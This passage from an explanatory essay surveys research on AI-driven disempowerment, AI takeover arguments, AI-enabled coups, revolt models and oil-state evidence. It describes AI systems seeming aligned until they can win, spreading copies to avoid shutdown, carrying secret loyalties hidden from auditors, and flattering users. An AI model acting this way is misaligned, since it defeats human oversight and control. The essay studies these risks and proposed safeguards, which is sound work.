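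Suppose voters get the government to tax the insurer and support the former clerks. The state would then be supporting people who once helped to fund it. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden". It protects the clerks' incomes, but those incomes now depend on the government staying responsive to voters when it has less reason to be.

A loop can also fade out. If each turn gave companies half as much new influence as the turn before, their total gain would never exceed twice the first one, but if each turn gave them 10% more than the last, the total would grow without limit. Kulveit and colleagues show that the links exist but don't estimate how strong they are. One of their examples is the tobacco industry, which used its money for decades to influence policy and public opinion. Many governments still eventually taxed cigarettes heavily and banned smoking indoors, so a rich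 industry can lose this kind of fight, though this one lost to voters who also had jobs and paid taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to start measuring the process, for instance by tracking AI's share of national output and the complexity of new laws. They also suggest limits on what AI systems may own or decide, but expect these to be mostly stopgaps, because the more a limit costs, the more companies gain by getting round it. They concede in their summary that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment.

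### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, reach a similar conclusion by asking what powerful organisations get from ordinary people. They answer that people bring in money, as taxes or profits, and affect whether the powerful stay in power, through votes or credible threats. A state builds schools partly because educated people produce more. Technology companies have offered skilled employees free meals and laundry because those employees could leave. If AI produced the money instead, states and companies would lose much of their reason to invest in people.

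The name "intelligence curse" comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to serve their citizens poorly. Drago and Laine expect the AI version to be worse. An oil state still needs some people to run its wells and its army, and it has a reason to develop other industries before the oil runs out. AI could do all of that work and wouldn't run out.

Drago and Laine expect companies to replace staff from the bottom up. A company first stops hiring juniors, then uses a bad quarter as an occasion for layoffs, and eventually needs only its top executives, or not even them. Drago and Laine also give a reason to expect a permanent underclass. Today, a rich investor still has to find talented people and persuade them to help, and those people sometimes end up more powerful than the investor. With advanced AI, the investor could buy talent directly. The best case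 they imagine is a much richer but static version of Norway, where people are important because of connections such as an uncle who once worked at OpenAI.

Customers' preference for humans may not be enough to protect some jobs. Most parents would prefer a human teacher, for instance, but Drago and Laine argue that somebody must still pay for the school, and that a state with no use for educated workers has no economic reason to do so. But states do spend money on people who bring in little revenue. They pay pensions to retired people, who vote in large numbers. The intelligence curse would therefore take full effect only if people lost the power of their votes as well as their work.

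Drago and Laine think people could lose political influence even under well-meaning leaders, because states that organise themselves in uncompetitive ways fall behind their rivals. Since industrialisation, competitive states have had educated and fairly free people. If AI made harsher states more competitive, decent governments might have to copy them. For example, a country that spent its AI revenue on a basic income could fall behind one that spent it on more AI.

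Drago and Laine's account is close to that of Kulveit and colleagues, but they differ over who would be left in charge. Drago and Laine expect people to control the powerful organisations "at least for a while". Kulveit and colleagues think everyone could lose control, including presidents and chief executives, because they too would have to keep handing decisions to AI to compete. If a few hundred people kept all the power for good, Drago and Laine would still be right about nearly everyone, even though Kulveit and colleagues would be wrong about humanity as a whole.

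Drago and Laine want to spread AI widely and align it to individual users, so that ordinary people still have something to contribute. But Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would stop institutions from drifting away from human interests.

### When a revolt is worth attempting

People who have lost their economic value might still be dangerous to a ruler. *Democracy Isn't Ready for the AI Revolution*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists surveillance and autonomous weapons alongside the loss of work as ways governments could come to depend less on the population. Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), who study why the powerful share power, use a simple condition for when the threat of revolt is credible. Acemoglu derives this condition for his students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence* (2026).

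Let Y be a country's total income, θ the share of it that goes to the rich, and N the number of other people. Without a revolt, each of those people gets (1 − θ)Y/N. A revolt destroys a share μ of the economy for good, but it always succeeds, and the winners divide everything that is left. Each of them then gets (1 − μ)Y/N. A revolt is worth attempting if the second amount is larger:

(1 − μ)Y/N > (1 − θ)Y/N, which means θ > μ

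In this model, people gain from a revolt only if the rich take a larger share of income than the revolt would destroy. Otherwise, the rich have no revolt to fear and never share anything.

Acemoglu links μ to people's ability to act together. μ changes over time, and he sets it to 1 when people can't organise at all, as if a revolt would destroy everything. Automated policing could raise μ by making it harder for people to organise and by making the fighting more destructive.

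The numbers below are invented. Total income is 100 throughout.

| | At the start | After automation | After automation and automated policing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share going to the rich (θ) | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Share a revolt would destroy (μ) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| Everyone else's income without a revolt | 54 | 32 | 32 |
| Everyone else's income after a revolt | 60 | 60 | 5 |
| Gain or loss from a revolt | +6 | +28 | −27 |

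At the start, everyone else would gain 6 units from a revolt. If the threat were constant and taxes had no side effects, the rich would have to hand over 6 units to prevent it. In the last column, the rich take far more than before, so everyone else has a much greater grievance. But they would lose most of what they have left if they revolted, so the threat is no longer credible and the rich can stop paying.

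Automation alone has the opposite effect. The concessions needed to prevent a revolt rise from 6 units to 28, because people have much less to lose. The threat of revolt disappears only when μ reaches 0.68. If automated policing raised μ only to 0.60, people would still gain 8 units by revolting, so they would have slightly more leverage than they started with. The timing of automated policing therefore matters a great deal. If it arrives after mass unemployment, people will have a period of unusual leverage in which they might win lasting protections.

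*Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) models automation and revolt together. In the model, each worker has a slightly different, imperfect impression of how strong the regime is and decides whether to join a revolt, which succeeds if enough workers join. Automation makes a successful revolt more likely because it widens the gap between owners and workers. Each company ignores its own small contribution to this danger, so companies together automate more than owners as a group would want.

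A state that acts for the owners can try to prevent a revolt by limiting automation, by paying for public goods that people would lose if they revolted, or by repression. Keeping people content costs more as the economy automates, while repression costs a fixed proportion of output however wide the gap between owners and workers becomes. Once there is enough capital, repression usually serves the owners better, and they can then automate further. In the long run, machines do every task and the state controls the workers by force.

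The state still pays people if repression is very expensive, or if the threat of revolt is so weak that a small payment is enough to prevent it. Cheap automated policing makes expensive repression less likely. The case of a weak threat is mildly hopeful, because people can still gain something from it, whereas in the simpler model they gain nothing unless their threat is credible. Democracy offers no lasting protection in the model, because the owners of capital gain more from supporting a coup as capital accumulates.

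### What the models leave out

The simple condition leaves out strikes. It includes automation only because automation makes the rich richer, so workers' loss of the power to stop work is in addition to everything in the table.

The condition also describes a country where most people can't vote. Acemoglu's fuller theory explains why rulers extend the vote. People can threaten a revolt today but may not be able to next year, so they don't trust a promise of higher taxes on the rich. Giving them the vote makes the promise believable, because they can then set the taxes themselves. The vote is supposed to last after the threat of revolt has passed. Few people in Denmark or Canada have feared a revolution in recent decades, and both countries still tax the rich to support the poor. But both have needed their workers throughout, so they don't show what would happen if workers were no longer needed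 either.

This account also leaves out laws and norms. A general may refuse to join a coup because it's wrong, and a company may obey a court it could safely ignore. Drago and Laine accept that cultures and institutions change slowly, but think that incentives eventually outweigh them. If they are right, norms would mostly delay the loss of influence, though a delay of a few decades could be enough to write better rules.

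The elite in the model also acts as one person. Real elites aren't always the rich, and Acemoglu and Robinson cite white people in South Africa and, at some periods, the military in Argentina. Real elites also disagree among themselves. A government that wanted to restrain AI companies, for example, might seek public support and offer something in return. This could help people who couldn't win a revolt, but only if their support still decides something, such as an election.

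Revolts are harder than they look, because anyone who stays at home while others fight gets the same benefits if the revolt succeeds, without the danger. Many populations have therefore put up with rulers they would have been better off overthrowing.

### Whether people could correct a slow loss

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thinks gradual disempowerment is less urgent than a coup or an AI takeover. A coup could be over before anyone had time to respond. In rough notes called *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that during a slow loss of power, people could see what was going wrong and would have far better AI to help them fix it. They would also have a strong reason to act if everyone were losing out.

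Kulveit and colleagues reply that the process damages people's means of correcting it, and that people may not recognise some of the harm. The clerks in the insurance example notice at once, but noticing isn't enough to stop the harm. In 1987, governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, two years after scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. Governments have known about climate change for decades but have done much less about it, partly because much more money depends on fossil fuels than on those chemicals, and a great deal of money would depend on AI too.

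Davidson also doubts that the people at the top would lose power if AI does what they want. When an AI system does the work, the income goes to its owner. Competition doesn't require AI systems to own anything, because a person can tell them to invest freely and still keep the profits. A few dozen people run the leading governments and AI companies. They could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and they are few enough to make a deal with one another. Davidson guesses that a world in which all humans lose power despite aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

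Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument by Beren Millidge that owning capital doesn't secure power when technology changes fast. England's landed aristocrats were in a very strong position when the industrial revolution began and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But the entrepreneurs were people too, so the example is better evidence that new owners can displace old ones than that machines can displace owners.

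Davidson disagrees with Kulveit and colleagues about whether a small elite would also lose power, but largely agrees with them about what would happen to everyone else. He finds their argument much more convincing if it ends with a few owners and officials still in charge. He notes that those owners and officials wouldn't have to seize power, because they could let markets and politics take their course.

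He also tries to make the strongest case that everyone would lose. In this scenario, about 20 AI companies compete across several rival blocs. Customers prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant dangers, so companies supply them. People who hand more decisions to AI get ahead of their neighbours, and come to believe that handing over decisions is right. Some people insist on truthful AI, but their share of wealth and influence keeps shrinking.

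Davidson found this scenario more convincing than he had expected. It requires AI that is aligned well enough not to seize power, but badly enough to keep misleading people for years. He doubts that such partial alignment would last. Fairly well-aligned AI could help researchers align it better, while badly misaligned AI might sabotage their work, which would lead to an ordinary AI takeover instead of a gradual loss of human influence.

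### Whether people would fight back

Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that accounts of a gradual loss of influence leave out most of what sociologists know about change. In these accounts, feedback always makes matters worse and the public does little. Jedlička thinks organised resistance is much more likely. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and today's displaced workers are often skilled professionals who may be better placed to organise. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI.

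People who expect AI to make them powerless may revolt or change the law before that happens, much as customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money. Jedlička calls a sudden break of this kind a "social singularity". He imagines a conflict between "AI loyalists", whose jobs depend on the AI industry, and radicals who have lost their livelihoods to it.

He is right that the accounts neglect opposition, but they do describe a mechanism. Kulveit and colleagues explain in some detail why a company would automate and why a government would then care less about its citizens. They also discuss revolt, and expect AI-powered security forces to predict unrest and shut it down.

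Acemoglu and colleagues' model includes much of the missing conflict, but that conflict doesn't save the workers. The owners turn to repression because the workers are dangerous. Timing could still help Jedlička's case, because people who fight while companies need employees and governments need human police have far more leverage than people who wait until they are no longer needed.

Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues fear, because countries differ so much. The European Union has long protected workers, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls companies. Kulveit and colleagues worry that countries that hold back would become weaker, leaving the strongest economies where people have the least influence. Whether that happens depends on how much a country gains by removing people from decisions. If the gain is small, cautious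 countries could survive for a long time. Chinese controls on companies would also do little to give ordinary Chinese people influence.

### Whether less human control would be bad

It isn't obvious what would be wrong with people losing control if they were healthy and rich, and wise AI systems ran the world and enjoyed good lives of their own. Davidson describes humans as selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and thinks it could be "a grave mistake" not to hand control to aligned AI. He suggests that human leaders might look like ten-year-olds making big decisions compared with such systems. Kulveit and colleagues themselves call the milder loss of cultural influence "not obviously bad in and of itself".

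One of their replies is that a prosperous world that people no longer direct might waste its resources, with almost all economic activity going into vast calculations for purposes that mean nothing to any human. They cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's image of a "Disneyland with no children", a civilisation that goes on growing with nobody left to experience it. This reply works only if the AI systems have no experiences that matter. If they are conscious and their lives are good, the resources aren't wasted, and the complaint is only that humans get a smaller share. Nobody yet has a reliable way to tell whether AI systems have such experiences.

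Drago and Laine worry instead about having to depend on a ruler's goodwill, however pleasant the arrangement is. Abundance doesn't remove that danger, because greed and rivalry between states don't stop at any particular level of wealth. Someone who trusts aligned AI might answer that a ruler who cares about people will treat them well without having to fear them. This is reasonable if the AI is aligned with everyone, but if it is aligned with its owners, people depend on the kindness of those owners and of whoever inherits the machines.

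Both sides see promise in giving each person an AI delegate to represent their interests in politics. Davidson thinks this could fix many of the problems with oversight, and Kulveit and colleagues include it among their remedies. The delegates could follow laws and negotiations too complex for their clients, and warn the clients when a decision would be hard to reverse. But a government could ignore the delegates as easily as it ignored their clients, unless the delegates also controlled votes, money or something else it needed.

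## How AI, or a small group controlling it, could seize power

A sudden seizure of power would leave people much less time to respond than a gradual loss of influence would. AI systems might seize power for themselves, or a few people might seize it using AI that obeys them.

### Takeover by AI systems

Dung (2024), in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, concludes that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. The argument has five premises:

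1. By 2100, humanity will be able to build AI capable of permanently disempowering it.
2. If humanity can build such AI by then, it will.
3. If humanity builds such AI, some of it will be misaligned, which means that it won't try to do what its designers want.
4. If some of it is misaligned, some of it will try to disempower humanity.
5. If it tries, it will succeed.

Dung, a philosopher, compares people in this future to chimpanzees today, whose survival depends on human decisions they have no say in. He chose 2100 as a compromise between a later date, which would make the premises easier to believe, and an earlier one, which would make the conclusion more urgent.

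AI wouldn't have to be superintelligent to seize power. Dung thinks it might only need to beat people at a few skills that bring power, such as hacking and military strategy, because it could also think much faster than people and run as many copies. When he wrote, some critics held that language models lacked a basic ingredient of intelligence. That objection looks much weaker now that AI has settled famous open problems in mathematics. A better objection is that an AI that can outthink people may still be unable to overpower them. People build AI and can cut off its electricity, whereas chimpanzees had no such control over the humans who came to dominate them. But Dung expects people to give AI access to the internet and control of important infrastructure because that makes it more useful. It could then spread copies of itself and become very hard to switch off.

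People might also decide not to build such AI. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, which shows that restraint is possible. Dung replies that nuclear weapons are easier to restrain, because few states can build them, outsiders can monitor the work, and warheads don't make an economy grow. Computing power keeps getting cheaper, so he expects that many governments and companies, and eventually small groups, will be able to build dangerous AI. For the next decade, though, nuclear weapons may be a better comparison than he allows, because the most capable AI still comes from a few companies whose enormous data centres are about as easy to find as uranium plants.

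Dung expects some of this AI to be misaligned because designers have to specify what they want and also make sure the system still pursues it in situations unlike its training. Engineers now fix failures by trial and error, but if an AI system can take over, they might not get the chance to correct its first serious error. The main objection is that engineers can practise on weaker systems. If the lessons carry over, they could align the dangerous ones at the first attempt, then use well-aligned AI to guard against misaligned AI. Dung accepts that this could happen, but only if alignment is fairly easy, the first developer is responsible, and its AI is strong enough to stop everyone else's.

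Dung thinks misaligned AI would try to take over because power helps with almost any goal. As Bales showed, however, AI can gain power without people losing it. "Misaligned" also covers a very wide range of behaviour. A chatbot that flatters its users against its developer's wishes is misaligned in Dung's sense, but nobody expects it to pursue that goal by seizing power. Evidence that mild misalignment is common therefore doesn't show that the kind that leads to takeover attempts will be common too. But Dung's argument requires only one sufficiently capable and ambitious system among all those that people build by 2100.

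The last premise is true almost by definition, because Dung calls AI "capable" of disempowering humanity only if it would succeed whenever it tried. Most doubts about whether people could stop such an AI are therefore doubts about the first premise. Success also depends on what other AI systems exist, since a system that could overpower humanity on its own might fail if equally strong systems were helping people defend themselves.

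Dung invites readers to assign their own probabilities to the premises. If someone gives each of the first four an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, and treats the fifth as certain, the chance of disempowerment is 41% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). At 50% each, it is about 6%. Both figures are minimums, because humanity could also lose control in ways the argument doesn't cover.

In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) predict something worse than subordination. If researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like today's understanding, they write, "the expected outcome is human extinction". The group writes for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and includes Eliezer Yudkowsky. They argue that AI won't stop at human ability, and that superintelligent AI will very likely pursue goals, which will very likely be the wrong ones. They think a sufficiently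 aggressive policy response could still prevent extinction.

One of their examples is the board game Go. In about a year, AI went from never having won a match against even the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest. Human ability wasn't a natural stopping point. But Go has fixed rules, and a program can practise by playing itself millions of times. AI can't practise taking over the world in the same way, so it too might have to succeed at the first attempt.

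If Bensinger and colleagues are right about extinction, people would not survive to become subordinate to AI. Dung also thinks extinction is the most likely form of disempowerment. AI would need some reason to keep people alive in order to rule over them.

### The same steps with people in charge

Much of this argument still works if the AI obeys someone. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, describe how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize a state, including an established democracy. To get from an AI takeover to a coup, one mostly has to replace "misaligned" with "controlled by a small group":

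| | AI takeover | AI-enabled coup |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | People build AI strong enough to seize power | People build AI strong enough to seize power |
| Loyalty | The AI pursues goals its designers didn't want | The AI serves a few people instead of the law |
| Motive | Power helps with almost any goal | Some people want power, or fear what others would do with it |
| Concealment | The AI seems aligned until it can win | The AI seems to serve the public until its masters can win |
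| Result | AI systems rule | The small group rules |

Dung also writes that if many people can build or control such AI, somebody may use it to take over.

A coup could also turn into an AI takeover. Davidson and colleagues point out that a coup leader might rely on AI systems that pretend to be loyal and later seize power themselves. Someone whose AI was obviously disobedient would be less likely to attempt a coup with it.

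Davidson and colleagues think the most plausible plotters would start by seeking much less power than control of a state. Some might come to believe that a catastrophe will follow unless they take charge. Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how many people would want to seize a state.

The AI in these scenarios is better than top human experts at skills such as weapons development, persuasion and hacking, and many copies of it work at once. Davidson and colleagues use an estimate that the largest AI company in 2030 will have enough computers for about 10²³ basic calculations per second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, so the company could run between a million and ten billion AI workers if AI uses computing power as efficiently as the brain does.

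### How AI could replace a coup's supporters

Davidson and colleagues note that a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when they could keep other forces from intervening. But many other people still have to cooperate, if only by doing nothing. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, but elite troops didn't storm the parliament building where their opponents had gathered, and the coup collapsed within three days. Even after a successful coup, the new rulers need police officers, civil servants and other workers to keep working. Mature democracies almost never have coups, as 80,000 Hours observes.

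Davidson and colleagues identify three things that could remove this check: AI workforces loyal to one leader, AI with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the strongest AI.

A leader could build a loyal AI workforce openly. A president might insist that military robots obey the president's orders even when they are illegal, whereas human soldiers can refuse such orders. Even without robot soldiers, loyal AI in the civil service could make it much easier to watch people, censor them and pursue political opponents, until the president no longer had to worry about elections. The president could eventually replace even the allies who had helped, so those allies have good reason not to help.

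A military coup of this kind could happen only after the armed forces had handed much of their fighting to machines. Generals have reasons to be careful, if only because they might be replaced themselves. Davidson and colleagues worry that military competition could make them hurry. The plotters also wouldn't need the whole army, just as earlier plotters didn't.

An AI with a secret loyalty would behave like a spy, doing its official job and seeming to respect the law while working for someone else. Davidson and colleagues think the leaders of AI projects are most likely to arrange this, especially if they have already replaced their employees with AI, because then no employee could notice and object. Each generation of AI would help build the next and could pass the loyalty on, eventually to systems that governments and armies use.

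Researchers have built models that hide a goal until they can act on it, so the basic idea is more than speculation. Passing a loyalty through many generations would be much harder, because every new system would have to preserve it and hide it from every tester, and a single discovery could expose the plot. Davidson and colleagues expect detection to be very difficult if the project's AI is far ahead of the inspectors' AI. The plotters are taking an enormous risk if the two are nearly equal.

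The strongest AI might also be available to only a few people. Companies already use some models without releasing them, and executives or officials could keep the best ones to themselves, citing security. In the extreme case, one person would have the help of millions of superintelligent systems and nobody else would have any. The systems could look for weaknesses in the constitution, write propaganda, or design weapons without human engineers who might tell the press. They might also hack into robots the army already had, so even an army that bought lawful robots might not be safe.

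Exclusive access to advanced AI would make the other two dangers worse. A head of state could ask the AI how best to get loyal systems into the army, and a company head could use it to hide loyalties that nobody else's AI could find.

Someone who seized one government wouldn't control the world, because no single institution makes all the important decisions. Davidson and colleagues suggest that a coup in the country with the best AI could be a first step toward global control. Its new rulers might stop other countries from developing powerful AI, build weapons that made nuclear arsenals less important, or keep their economy growing faster than everyone else's.

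### Taking over without a coup

80,000 Hours describes two further routes to extreme power concentration. In one, a small group becomes so rich, possibly through economic growth alone, that it can bypass existing institutions. In the other, people lose the ability to understand what is happening and to act together in their own interests.

The profile combines these routes in a story about a fictional company, Apex AI. In 2029, its AI becomes as good at AI research as human scientists. The US government fears China, so it puts all American AI development under a secret council, and Apex gets three of the nine seats. Apex also supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. By 2032, AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. The president then proposes to block a merger that would give Apex and a rival 60% of the computing power behind American AI. The council's economic models,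 which run on Apex's technology, predict economic collapse if the merger is blocked, and the proposal is quietly dropped. Citizens who ask their own AI advisers hear that the merger serves the national interest. By 2035, the two companies' executives could openly seize the council but have no need to.

In this story, the American economy triples by 2035 while other countries stagnate. If a country starts with 25% of world output and triples it while everyone else's stays the same, it ends up with half (75 units out of 150). If it then grew by 30% a year while the rest of the world grew by 3%, its share would reach 90% in less than ten years. It could then outspend all possible enemies without having conquered anyone.

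However, other countries would see this coming and would have years to respond while their economies were still large enough to do so. They could also refuse to sell things the leading country needed. The United States, for example, still depends on Taiwan, which makes most of the world's most advanced chips.

Interfering with what people know is dangerous because most other defences depend on somebody noticing a problem. In the Apex story, thousands of forecasts and recommendations each lean slightly in the same direction, so there is no single big lie for a journalist to expose. But the story assumes that most people's AI advisers come from two companies with the same interest. The slant would be easier to spot if people could ask an independent company's AI, or a model on their own computer, the same question.

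According to the profile, these routes are likely to reinforce one another, since wealth buys political influence and a confused public can't resist either. Experts disagree about which route matters most. In the forum post *New 80k problem profile*, Hadshar suggests it may be power grabs, because it is hard for a single person to end up in charge without one. But the best time to stop a power grab may be early on, when it looks more like a gradual erosion of checks and balances.

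### How likely a tiny ruling group is

nonplus estimates that there is about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling the future. The estimate, which Forethought's newsletter carried in November 2026, adds up the chances of several routes.

Most of the risk involves a head of government. In one of the two largest routes, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI. Its ruler already commands the army and the courts, so the hardest part is catching up with countries that have better AI and more chips. In the other, a democratic head of government teams up with a leading AI company. The politician would contribute legal authority over the army, and the company would contribute AI that could replace uncooperative officials. They would start with better AI than the autocracy, but they would have to trust each other and get past judges, legislators, military officers and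 voters.

Routes in which the leader of an AI company takes power add up to only about 8%. The main obstacle is the government of the company's home country, which would probably notice the threat and could intervene. That reasoning depends on the threat being visible, so someone who expects secret loyalties to be undetectable should probably put the risk from companies higher.

The 23% also rests on two assumptions: superintelligence arrives this century, and researchers solve the alignment problem. To get the chance without these assumptions, one has to multiply by the probability that both come true. Suppose there is an 80% chance of superintelligence this century and, if it arrives, a 60% chance that researchers will have solved alignment. These two values are only illustrations:

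0.8 × 0.6 × 0.23 ≈ 0.11

The chance would then be about 11%. It would fall to between 3% and 4% if the two figures were 50% and 30%, and rise to about 20% if they were 95% and 90%.

A low result isn't necessarily reassuring. The calculation leaves out futures in which superintelligence arrives and alignment fails, which are the futures in which Dung expects AI to take over. In the 80% and 60% example, these futures have a probability of 32% (0.8 × 0.4). The calculation also leaves out coups that need only weaker AI and rule by any group of 25 or more people.

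nonplus gives wide ranges and says they come from combining overall gut estimates with a simple model, whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Using a model can make these guesses consistent with one another without making them well informed. The post also isn't fully independent of *AI-Enabled Coups* or the 80,000 Hours profile, because all three have links to Forethought, where Davidson and Hadshar work.

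### Reasons it might not happen

Almost everyone has a reason to resist an AI-enabled seizure of power, including most of the people who are powerful now, because very few of them would end up in control. 80,000 Hours counts this as a reason for optimism. But people can resist only if they understand what is happening in time to act. Their resistance could also move the danger elsewhere. A government might take over an AI company to stop its chief executive from becoming too powerful, but this would give a head of government control of the company's AI, and nonplus considers heads of government the larger risk.

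Perhaps no company will get far enough ahead of its competitors to seize power. Goldstein and Salib argued that followers can catch up with the best models cheaply, and AI could also help citizens scrutinise their governments or take part in more decisions directly. If leads stayed short, inspectors would have a much better chance of finding secret loyalties, and nobody would have exclusive access to the strongest AI for long. Short leads would offer less protection against commanders whose robot soldiers obey only them, because these commanders need control of the soldiers in the capital more than they need superior AI. Davidson and colleagues therefore see a serious risk even with several equally capable AI companies, though they think a single leading project would be significantly more dangerous. Stead and Hobbs add that AI might give attackers an advantage over defenders, in which case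 a small lead could be enough to seize power.

Some people might even prefer power to be concentrated, because a single project wouldn't have to race anyone and could take more care over alignment. Suppose the world faced a 30% chance of an AI takeover, and rule by a few people would remove that risk but be a tenth as bad as a takeover. If a takeover counts as a loss of 100, a coup looks better on these invented numbers, because rule by a few people would be a loss of 10 and the expected loss without it would be 30.

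The calculation assumes that the coup would prevent an AI takeover, but the coup could make one easier. The plotters would have to trust AI with weapons and institutions, and would struggle to find people to supervise it because most people would oppose the plot. Davidson and colleagues advise governments to avoid a single centralised AI project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, and to build in protections against coups if they create one.

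Warnings about coups could also encourage people to attempt them. A politician who reads that AI makes coups easier might try to seize power before someone else does, or might put allies in charge of AI companies as a precaution, which would look much like a power grab to everyone else. 80,000 Hours thinks that badly executed plans could backfire, and advises most people to bear the risk in mind for now rather than work on it directly.

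The general idea is not secret, though. In 1920, Čapek was already writing about governments buying robot soldiers. Davidson and colleagues want people to agree on protections now, while even the most powerful leaders can't be sure a coup would benefit them. Leaders who pull ahead will find that argument less persuasive, so it is probably strongest today.

### Proposed safeguards

Davidson and colleagues recommend safeguards for both AI companies and governments. Each of the main ones has an obvious weakness:

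| Safeguard | What it would block | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that AI must obey the law and refuse to help with coups | AI workforces loyal to one leader | The leader demands a version without the rules |
| Independent audits of models, their training data and the code used to train them | Secret loyalties | The auditors' tools are too weak |
| Security measures that bind even senior executives | Secret tampering and access to models without guardrails | The executives control the security staff |
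| Access to the strongest AI for several independent parties | Exclusive access | The parties work together, or one of them misuses it |
| Several suppliers of military AI | One company's secret loyalty spreading through the whole army | The suppliers build on the same model |
| A limit on how much military AI one person can command | A coup by a single commander | Several commanders join forces |
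| Reports to outsiders on what AI can do and how companies use their computers | A hidden lead | The reports are false or late |

Rules are useful only if AI systems follow them under pressure, so Davidson and colleagues also want several independent groups to try to make the systems break the rules. Companies could write the rules into their contracts with governments, though a government may not accept such limits, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic illustrates.

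Davidson and colleagues accept that a leader who was gaining power could remove many of these protections, but they think some would be harder to remove than others. A president can dismiss an inspector, for instance, but can't easily rewrite a restriction that a separate company has built into its AI. Protections might also stop some people from considering a coup, because people are more likely to think about seizing power when they see a clear opportunity. The protections have to be in place before AI can meaningfully help plotters.

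Several of the safeguards would also help against an AI takeover. An audit for loyalty to a chief executive might also find goals that nobody intended, and strong security makes it harder for people or AI systems to tamper with the next model.

Sharing strong AI makes a coup harder, but if it lets more organisations build such AI, there are more chances for one of them to build a misaligned system, which is what Dung fears. Governments could ease this trade-off by letting more people use the strongest AI without letting more people build or alter it. Legislators, courts and auditors would then have AI advice as good as the president's. They would still depend on the few developers to keep the systems running and not to give the president a better version.

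## What history shows about rulers who did not need their people

Some past rulers could do without their people's taxes, military service or particular skills, though none could do without all three. If people have influence because rulers need them, we would expect the people under those rulers to have lost some of their influence.

### Oil and democracy

A rentier state gets most of its money from a resource and little from taxing its people's work. Oil is the usual resource, because it brings in a lot of money and takes few people to produce. Drago and Laine's "intelligence curse" extends this idea to AI.

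*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 on a 0-to-10 scale of democracy. It adjusted for income, the size of the Muslim population, membership of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and how democratic each state had been five years earlier. The results implied that oil would lower the score of a state as reliant on oil exports as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait by about 1.5 points.

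Two other results fit the leverage argument. Exports of food and other crops, which take far more workers to produce, didn't make states less democratic. States that raised more of their revenue by taxing people and companies were more democratic. When Ross took taxes into account, the effect of oil shrank by 17%, so taxes may explain some of that effect but probably not most of it. The political scientist John Waterbury, whom Ross quotes, doubts that taxes explain even that much in the Middle East, where heavy taxes led to revolts but not to demands for democracy.

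*Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) used records going back to 1800, in effect comparing each country with its own past, and found no resource curse. Ross had earlier tried something similar and reported in a footnote that oil's effect was no longer statistically significant.

The two methods can disagree. Suppose a kingdom scores 1 out of 10 before it finds oil and still scores 1 forty years later. Comparing its scores before and after suggests that oil had no effect. But if a similar kingdom without oil rose from 1 to 6 over the same period, oil may have kept the first kingdom from gaining five points. Comparing the two kingdoms can also mislead, because they may differ in religion, colonial history or neighbours, and any of these could be the real cause.

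Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and concluded that both sides were partly right. They found no strong evidence of an oil curse before the 1970s, but a pronounced one from about 1980. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers became democratic at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, other countries did so more than twice as often as oil producers.

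Andersen and Ross attribute the change to who received the money. A few foreign companies took most of the profit from oil in poorer countries until the 1970s, when governments nationalised the industry or forced better terms on the companies. This suggests that oil helps autocrats only when they can collect the proceeds. Likewise, AI could free a government from depending on its taxpayers only if the government could collect enough from whoever owned the AI.

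Researchers still disagree about whether oil helps sustain autocracy. Waldner and Smith argue in *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics* that oil helped determine which places on the Arabian Peninsula became independent countries. If so, a data set of existing countries contains too many oil-rich monarchies. When they correct for this, they find that oil has a negligible effect on whether autocracies survive. In *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent also find no robust long-run effect of oil on democracy.

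More recent evidence comes from *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022), which followed 36 countries after their oil production peaked. Ten years after the peak, 33 were more democratic. Democracy was spreading in much of the world for part of this time, but 15 years after the peak, the countries' democracy scores had also risen by about 9 percentage points relative to the general trend among the 36. Government revenue fell, protests for democracy increased, and elections became more competitive.

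This is some of the best evidence for the leverage argument, because it shows people gaining influence as their government lost its other source of money. It also doesn't depend on comparing Gulf monarchies with countries that have little in common with them. But the 36 countries remained much less democratic than countries without oil.

### Norway and Kuwait

Norway had been electing parliaments for generations when it struck oil in 1969, and it is still one of the world's most democratic countries. According to a study Ross cites, Kuwait's ruling family had relied on merchants for money and became less accountable to them after oil was discovered. Kuwaitis have had an elected parliament for most of the time since 1963, but in 2024 the emir suspended it for up to four years. They pay no income tax and receive free health care, and most who have jobs work for the state. Many citizens of other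 Gulf monarchies are also well off but have little power.

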